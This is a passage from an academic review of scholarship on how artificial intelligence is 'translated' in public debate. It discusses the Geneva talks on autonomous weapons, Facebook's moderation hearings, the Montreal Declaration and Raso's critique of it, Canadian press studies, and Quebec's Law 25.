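On the third case, Roberge and colleagues refer in their abstract to the "normative renegotiations surrounding the gradual introduction of 'killer robots' in military engagements", but do not name the norms or the negotiators there. The most likely forum is Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has protocols on arms such as landmines. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army used them regularly, and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite this as a precedent.

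A group of governmental experts began work in November 2017 and met twice in 2018. It had to settle what counted as an autonomous weapon, whether the existing laws of war were enough, and what part humans must keep in decisions to use force. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty, while France and Germany proposed a political declaration. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed treaty negotiations. The group works by consensus, so any delegation could block a proposal. In August 2018 it agreed on a list of possible guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

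Campaigners make several arguments for a ban on killer robots. A machine may fail to tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender. If it kills the wrong person, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame another. Leaders may go to war more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Some also hold that letting a machine decide whether a person dies is wrong in itself, however accurate the machine is. Better technology could in principle answer the first argument, but not the last.

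The main argument for such weapons is that they could be more humane than soldiers. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and need not shoot first to protect itself. In a paper for the April 2018 meeting, the US delegation listed humanitarian benefits of autonomy, including more precise strikes. This argument should carry some weight, because soldiers do commit atrocities and a ban might lead to more deaths if the machines really were better. But hitting a target precisely is a different skill from choosing the right one. Arkin also compares actual soldiers with a machine that engineers have yet to build, much as Zuckerberg compared actual reviewers with future software. An army could only partly test the claim before a war, because an enemy would try to deceive the system in ways nobody had rehearsed.

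### Agreeing on "meaningful human control"

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It spread easily because hardly anyone would argue against such control. Suppose an army launches a drone that circles over a valley for two hours and attacks any vehicle its software classifies as a rocket launcher. An officer chose the valley, the period and the type of target, and can recall the drone. The officer's government may say that this is meaningful control. A campaigner may answer that the drone destroyed a lorry carrying pipes, and that no human had looked at the lorry first. Both can sign a text that requires meaningful human control and still disagree about whether drones of this kind meet the requirement.

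The US government prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commits it to less, since the appropriate level might sometimes be very low. A narrow definition can also limit what a government commits to. In a 2018 position paper, China defined autonomous weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. A government can safely support a ban on such weapons because no army would want them.

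These manoeuvres resemble the avoidance of commitment that Roberge and colleagues find in Montreal, but here the critics supplied the language, and governments that opposed their treaty had to respond to it. Vague wording also has a legitimate use in diplomacy because it keeps the parties talking until they can agree on details, though after eight years it is open to question whether they have.

The convention's members have not agreed on a treaty, but in 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the urgency of the matter by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. The expert group then discussed elements of a possible instrument, and its mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026.

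Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all of them belong to the convention, they are about three quarters of its 128 parties. The diplomats still could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and the talks ended with what Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls a minimal consensus. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued that week, still uses the critics' phrase, calling on states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control".

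### Who can object

The three cases differ most in what an objector can do. In Montreal the organisers invited objections and then decided which to use. In Washington the objectors could make law, but each senator had only five minutes, and they depended for many of the facts on Zuckerberg, who often promised that his team would follow up. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's preliminary transcript, *Facebook* (2018), Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, describes a cycle in which a company apologises, Congress holds a hearing, "and then nothing happens".

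Pallone was partly wrong. Facebook removed the opioid advertisements because of McKinley's questions, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Pushes Zuckerberg for Answers on User Data Protection*. In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over how it handled users' privacy and imposed new oversight. The article's thesis depends on signs like these that criticism has worked. The larger of the two, the FTC's action, concerned privacy, for which Zuckerberg had not offered AI as the remedy.

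In Geneva every government has something close to a veto, while campaigners and the Red Cross can speak but cannot vote. This helps whichever side is content with no agreement. States that are developing autonomous weapons can withhold their consent to a treaty and keep building the weapons, without having to persuade anyone that they are humane.

Callon's concept of translation explains Montreal best, because the drafters needed other people to accept their definition of the problem, and the Quebec government did. Facebook, by contrast, could have automated its moderation even if every senator had rejected Zuckerberg's account of AI, because it owned the platform and stood to save money. In Geneva, the campaigners persuaded most states to support binding rules, but there is still no treaty. Translation describes well how people argued in these two cases, but ownership, cost and Geneva's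 voting rule explain more of what happened.

One can fairly read Callon's concept of translation as covering devices as well as words, which would bring Facebook's software and the consensus rule into the analysis. But a concept widened to include whatever decided each outcome would fit all three cases without explaining why they ended differently.

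## Reception and later evidence (2020–2026)

Most of the works known to cite "How to translate artificial intelligence?" come from people who have worked with Roberge. Senneville and Blottiere cite it in theses that Roberge supervised, and McKelvey, Redden and colleagues cite it in a paper that Roberge co-wrote. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists the article in an online citation library, which makes it easier to find but doesn't show that anyone has used it. There seems to be no reliable, dated count of its citations and no published direct criticism of it. The lack of criticism may mean that scholars agree with the article, or that the people most likely to object, such as the Declaration's drafters, never came across it.

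### Responsible AI as a kind of law

Raso, a law professor at McGill University, engages with the article most fully. Raso reviewed the published articles on the Montreal Declaration and found only six, five from the humanities and social sciences, one from computer science, and none by legal scholars. Any serious article would stand out in so small a field, so Raso's six references to "How to translate artificial intelligence?" are a poor measure of its wider influence.

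Raso treats "responsible AI" as a movement that produces something resembling public law, the law that governs how state bodies treat people. Its members consult the public and publish general principles for others to apply, much as a legislature or an agency would, but without legal authority. They also use terms similar to legal ones, promising transparency where public law might give a person the right to see a file, and explainable decisions where it might require reasons. Lawyers and engineers also work under broad principles, but their professions have someone who hears complaints and can impose penalties.

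For this argument, Raso uses the article's account of problematisation in Montreal and its phrase "cottage industry" for technologists' efforts to govern themselves. Raso also cites the article for the fact that the office of Quebec's chief scientist promoted and relied on the Declaration. Raso adds the argument that two distinctions, or "binaries", limited what the drafters could see.

One is the distinction between artificial and natural intelligence. The Declaration's preamble contrasts autonomous systems with human beings, who supposedly used to process large quantities of information by themselves. Raso replies that people have always needed colleagues, filing systems and institutions to do this, just as computers need people to design them and label their data. For example, a welfare office might wrongly stop a family's benefit because a program flagged the file, the database held an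 old address, and a clerk confirmed the result while trying to meet a manager's target of forty files. Investigators who ask only whether the machine or the human decided will miss most of what went wrong. Raso calls this way of thinking individualising because it splits up a process in which many parties produce a decision together.

The other binary separates AI's future effects from its present and past ones. The Declaration's title refers to the "development" of AI, and its principles treat harm as something that may happen later. But governments already use automated tools, for instance to assess visa applications in batches, and a new system that learns from old records will inherit the mistakes in them. Raso suspects that the consultations focused on hypothetical futures, and the workshop scenarios partly support this.

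Raso is less convincing on the clause that AI must serve the well-being of "all sentient beings". Raso connects the clause with longtermism and transhumanism, and worries that a "responsible" system could sort people by sentience. Philosophers normally use the phrase to include animals, not to exclude people. Raso also writes that hierarchies of race and gender "appear perfectly acceptable" under the Declaration, but this overlooks the rule against discrimination in sub-principle 6.1.

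Raso argues that principles should give specific duties to specific parties, such as whoever builds the database or trains the front-line staff. Their drafters should also invite people who disagree with them, including scholars of race, disability and technology, whom Raso finds missing from the Declaration's team. Raso calls the first recommendation "infrastructural" and avoids the word "network", because describing a network of actors, as Callon does, can make them look more equal than they are. In the welfare office, the clerk and the software supplier are both actors, but only the supplier can change the program. Raso directs this point at Callon's school in general, not at Roberge, but it is the nearest thing in print to a criticism of the article's framework. It also fits the cases of Facebook and Geneva, where ownership and voting rules mattered more than wording.

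Raso's fieldwork raises a different difficulty. At AI events in Montreal and Toronto and in interviews, Raso met "consistent and obstinate resistance, even hostility" among developers towards knowledge that disturbed their picture of the future. Raso also recalls that Google fired Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 after Gebru refused to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models. A company that fires its critic is not treating criticism as useful feedback. Companies can do both, absorbing objections in published principles while excluding the people who make them. But Roberge and colleagues' "cybernetic" thesis is then incomplete without an account of when to expect each response. Raso quotes the article's line about recycled criticism but doesn't address this question.

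### Element AI and the Canadian press

In 2022, Roberge, Dandurand, Morin and Senneville published a study of Element AI in the French journal *Réseaux*, examining a failure, which the 2020 article had not done. Bengio and several partners founded the company in 2016, and it became the best-known start-up of the Montreal hub. The American software company ServiceNow bought it in late 2020. The study's title, as the INRS repository lists it, translates roughly as "Do narwhals and unicorns hide away to die? On cybernetics, governance and Element AI". (A narwhal is Canadian slang for a unicorn, a start-up worth more than a billion dollars.) The title reuses two key terms from the 2020 article.

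Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues cite the Element AI study when they suggest that the hype had begun to fade after the sale. They write this in *Entraîner l'actualité*, the French edition of a 2022 report that Roberge co-directed. After the sale, local newsrooms gave somewhat more attention to how rarely companies in Quebec managed to put AI to use. This is closer to a test than anything in the Montreal case because the sale was an event outside the speeches and made the old justifications harder to repeat.

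In 2022 *La Presse* reported that only 6% of Quebec companies used AI. The columnist Jean-Philippe Décarie saw this as a missed opportunity and called for faster adoption. A few weeks later Forum IA Québec, which the provincial government had created to promote AI, released a study it had commissioned that ranked Quebec among the world's leaders and gave the government's strategy a good mark. Mahdi Khelfaoui, a specialist in measuring research, objected in an opinion piece that the strategy score depended partly on how much the government had spent. Décarie, like Zuckerberg on content moderation, treated a shortfall as a reason for more of the technology. His argument is good evidence for the cybernetic thesis from outside the three original cases.

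The press report draws on much more material. Dandurand and colleagues collected 7,244 articles on AI published between 2012 and 2021 in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*, and interviewed 14 journalists. They used software to identify the people and organisations named in the articles. They also used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, and sorted the resulting 39 French and 55 English topics into broader themes.

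Business, the economy and funding accounted for 2,526 articles, and possible applications such as health care and transport for 2,010. Nearly 45% of the French-language coverage ran in the business pages. Computer scientists were the most visible experts, while no critical researcher appeared more than 40 times in ten years. One journalist said that the press presents new technologies in a "wow" way 90% of the time. The topic counts are rough, and some topics were about iA Financial Group, an insurer whose name matches the French abbreviation for AI. But the new data broadly support the 2020 claim that a fairly narrow group of spokespeople told the public what AI was.

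The report is weaker on the Declaration. Dandurand and colleagues write that voluntary commitments to vague principles eclipsed the debate about regulation, citing the 2020 article as support. To test this, they would have had to count articles about regulation before and after December 2018. Some of their material also points the other way. Calls for stricter rules were an important topic in the press, mostly in connection with privacy and surveillance, and the law professor Pierre Trudel argued repeatedly in *Le Devoir* for a modern legal framework. A freelancer they interviewed thought that journalists had covered AI ethics very well and "perhaps too much" at times, which seems to echo the report's complaint unintentionally.

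### Controversies that did not cool

The same report contains the clearest counterexample to the idea that institutions neutralise criticism. Sidewalk Labs hired the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian for the Quayside project in Toronto. According to Dandurand and colleagues, this gave the project legitimacy and helped neutralise the debate about data. The debate returned when the company developed software that mapped people's commutes from their phone apps. Sidewalk Labs responded by proposing a category of depersonalised "urban data" and an independent trust to manage it in the public interest.

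This was a cybernetic response in Roberge, Senneville and Morin's sense, because Sidewalk Labs adjusted its design in response to an objection. The change made matters worse. Cavoukian and others resigned, residents organised under the name #BlockSidewalk, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued all three levels of government. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in 2020, though the critics were not the only reason. The pandemic had just begun, and a new provincial government was less keen on the plan.

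Clearview AI, a less dramatic example, is an American company that built a facial recognition tool from photographs on social media without the consent of the people in them. It supplied the tool to Canada's national police force and nearly twenty other police services in the country. It withdrew from Canada while the federal privacy commissioner was investigating. The Declaration's critics never had an institution with legal powers, like the commissioner, on their side.

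In *Freezing out*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) ask the opposite question: why most AI stories never become controversies. Like the press report, the article combines interviews with French- and English-speaking journalists and topic modelling of five major newspapers. "Freezing out" is their name for processes of translation that cool debate over a technology's merits. They find that journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and governments build up and promote Canada's AI sector through the routines of making news.

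In the press report, a journalist described such a routine, explaining that reporters usually cover the company that receives money and seldom the people who control the funding. Scale AI, a consortium in Montreal, managed more than C$280 million of public investment in 2020–21, yet it came up only occasionally in the 14 interviews. This extends the 2020 framework considerably, because deadlines and habits can produce silence without a "discursive entrepreneur" or anyone suppressing the subject.

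Showing that something froze a debate is harder than showing that somebody won it. Dandurand and colleagues compare newspapers with research and policy debates and find the newspapers less contentious, but newspapers probably contain less dispute than academic journals on most technical subjects. Comparing countries would be more informative. In France, national newspapers took up the risks of AI in 2015, after well-known scientists and entrepreneurs signed an open letter about autonomous weapons. Coverage rose sharply in 2018, when President Macron announced a national AI strategy. Large technology companies and politicians dominated French coverage between 2016 and 2019, although a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee formed a small separate group.

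If industry and government also led the discussion in France, then conditions particular to Montreal, such as the fame of one scientist, explain less than the Canadian studies imply. The French case shows that a warning can put AI on the agenda. But the people who signed that letter were hardly outsiders, so the case doesn't show that ordinary critics could have done the same.

The Canadian newspaper data end in 2021, before ChatGPT. Roberge's group has since studied researchers. Shaping AI's *Sciences et dissonances*, which Roberge directed, examines the "multiple discourses" of Canadian AI research from 2012 to 2023, drawing on scientists' accounts of their experiences. McKelvey (2024), a scholar from the same circle, introduces a journal issue on AI and publicity with several colleagues and discusses a leak by testers of an OpenAI product who refused to stay silent before its launch. McKelvey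 sees AI's publicity as something that "remains a point of contention and struggle", which is quite different from a frozen debate.

### Voluntary principles and binding law

The claim that ethical declarations take the place of regulation is the easiest part of this work to compare with later events. Roberge, Senneville and Morin applied Ben Wagner's phrase "an escape from regulation" to the Montreal Declaration, but Wagner did not share that view of it. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Wagner criticised ethical frameworks that have no clear institutions behind them, but said "I explicitly wouldn't include the Montreal declaration in this". Wagner's criteria for a good framework include participation by outsiders, external oversight and transparent decisions. The Declaration does well on participation but has no external oversight, so the exemption may be generous.

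Bengio called for legislation in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and that July he asked US senators for regulation. The dates are more useful than the drafters' intentions for judging whether the Declaration itself delayed legislation.

Binding rules followed fairly soon. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, four months after the Declaration's launch. It requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them, and Raso reports that they have been completing these assessments slowly but steadily. Quebec adopted a new privacy statute, Law 25, in September 2021. Since September 2023, it has required companies and public bodies to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. Anyone affected can ask for the reasons and the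 "principal factors and parameters" behind the decision, and can put their case to a member of staff. Companies that ignore these duties risk penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The Declaration has a very similar clause, under which justifying a decision means disclosing "the most important factors and parameters" that shaped it. Quebec's legislators may have borrowed the wording, but European data protection law, which also covers automated decisions, is at least as likely a source. The Declaration's voluntary principles did not prevent Quebec, where they were produced, from passing an enforceable version of one of their main demands within three years.

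The attempt at a general AI law fared worse. The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. In September 2023, while Parliament was still considering the bill, the government asked companies to sign a voluntary code for generative AI as a stopgap. The bill died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all pending government bills, but the code remained in place. This is the best evidence for the displacement claim, because officials could point to the code while they had no statute. But it concerns a different voluntary text, and a crisis in the governing party led to the prorogation. Critics of AI companies also caused some of the delay, because they thought the bill was weak and wanted the government to start again.

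Law 25 has a gap that Raso's argument helps to explain. Its rules on automated decisions apply only where no human takes part. In the welfare office, the program recommended stopping the benefit and a clerk confirmed it, perhaps in half a minute. The family could still use any appeal the benefit scheme offers, but these rules would not give it the right to learn which factors the program used. An agency could therefore avoid the duty to disclose those factors by having a clerk confirm the program's recommendations.
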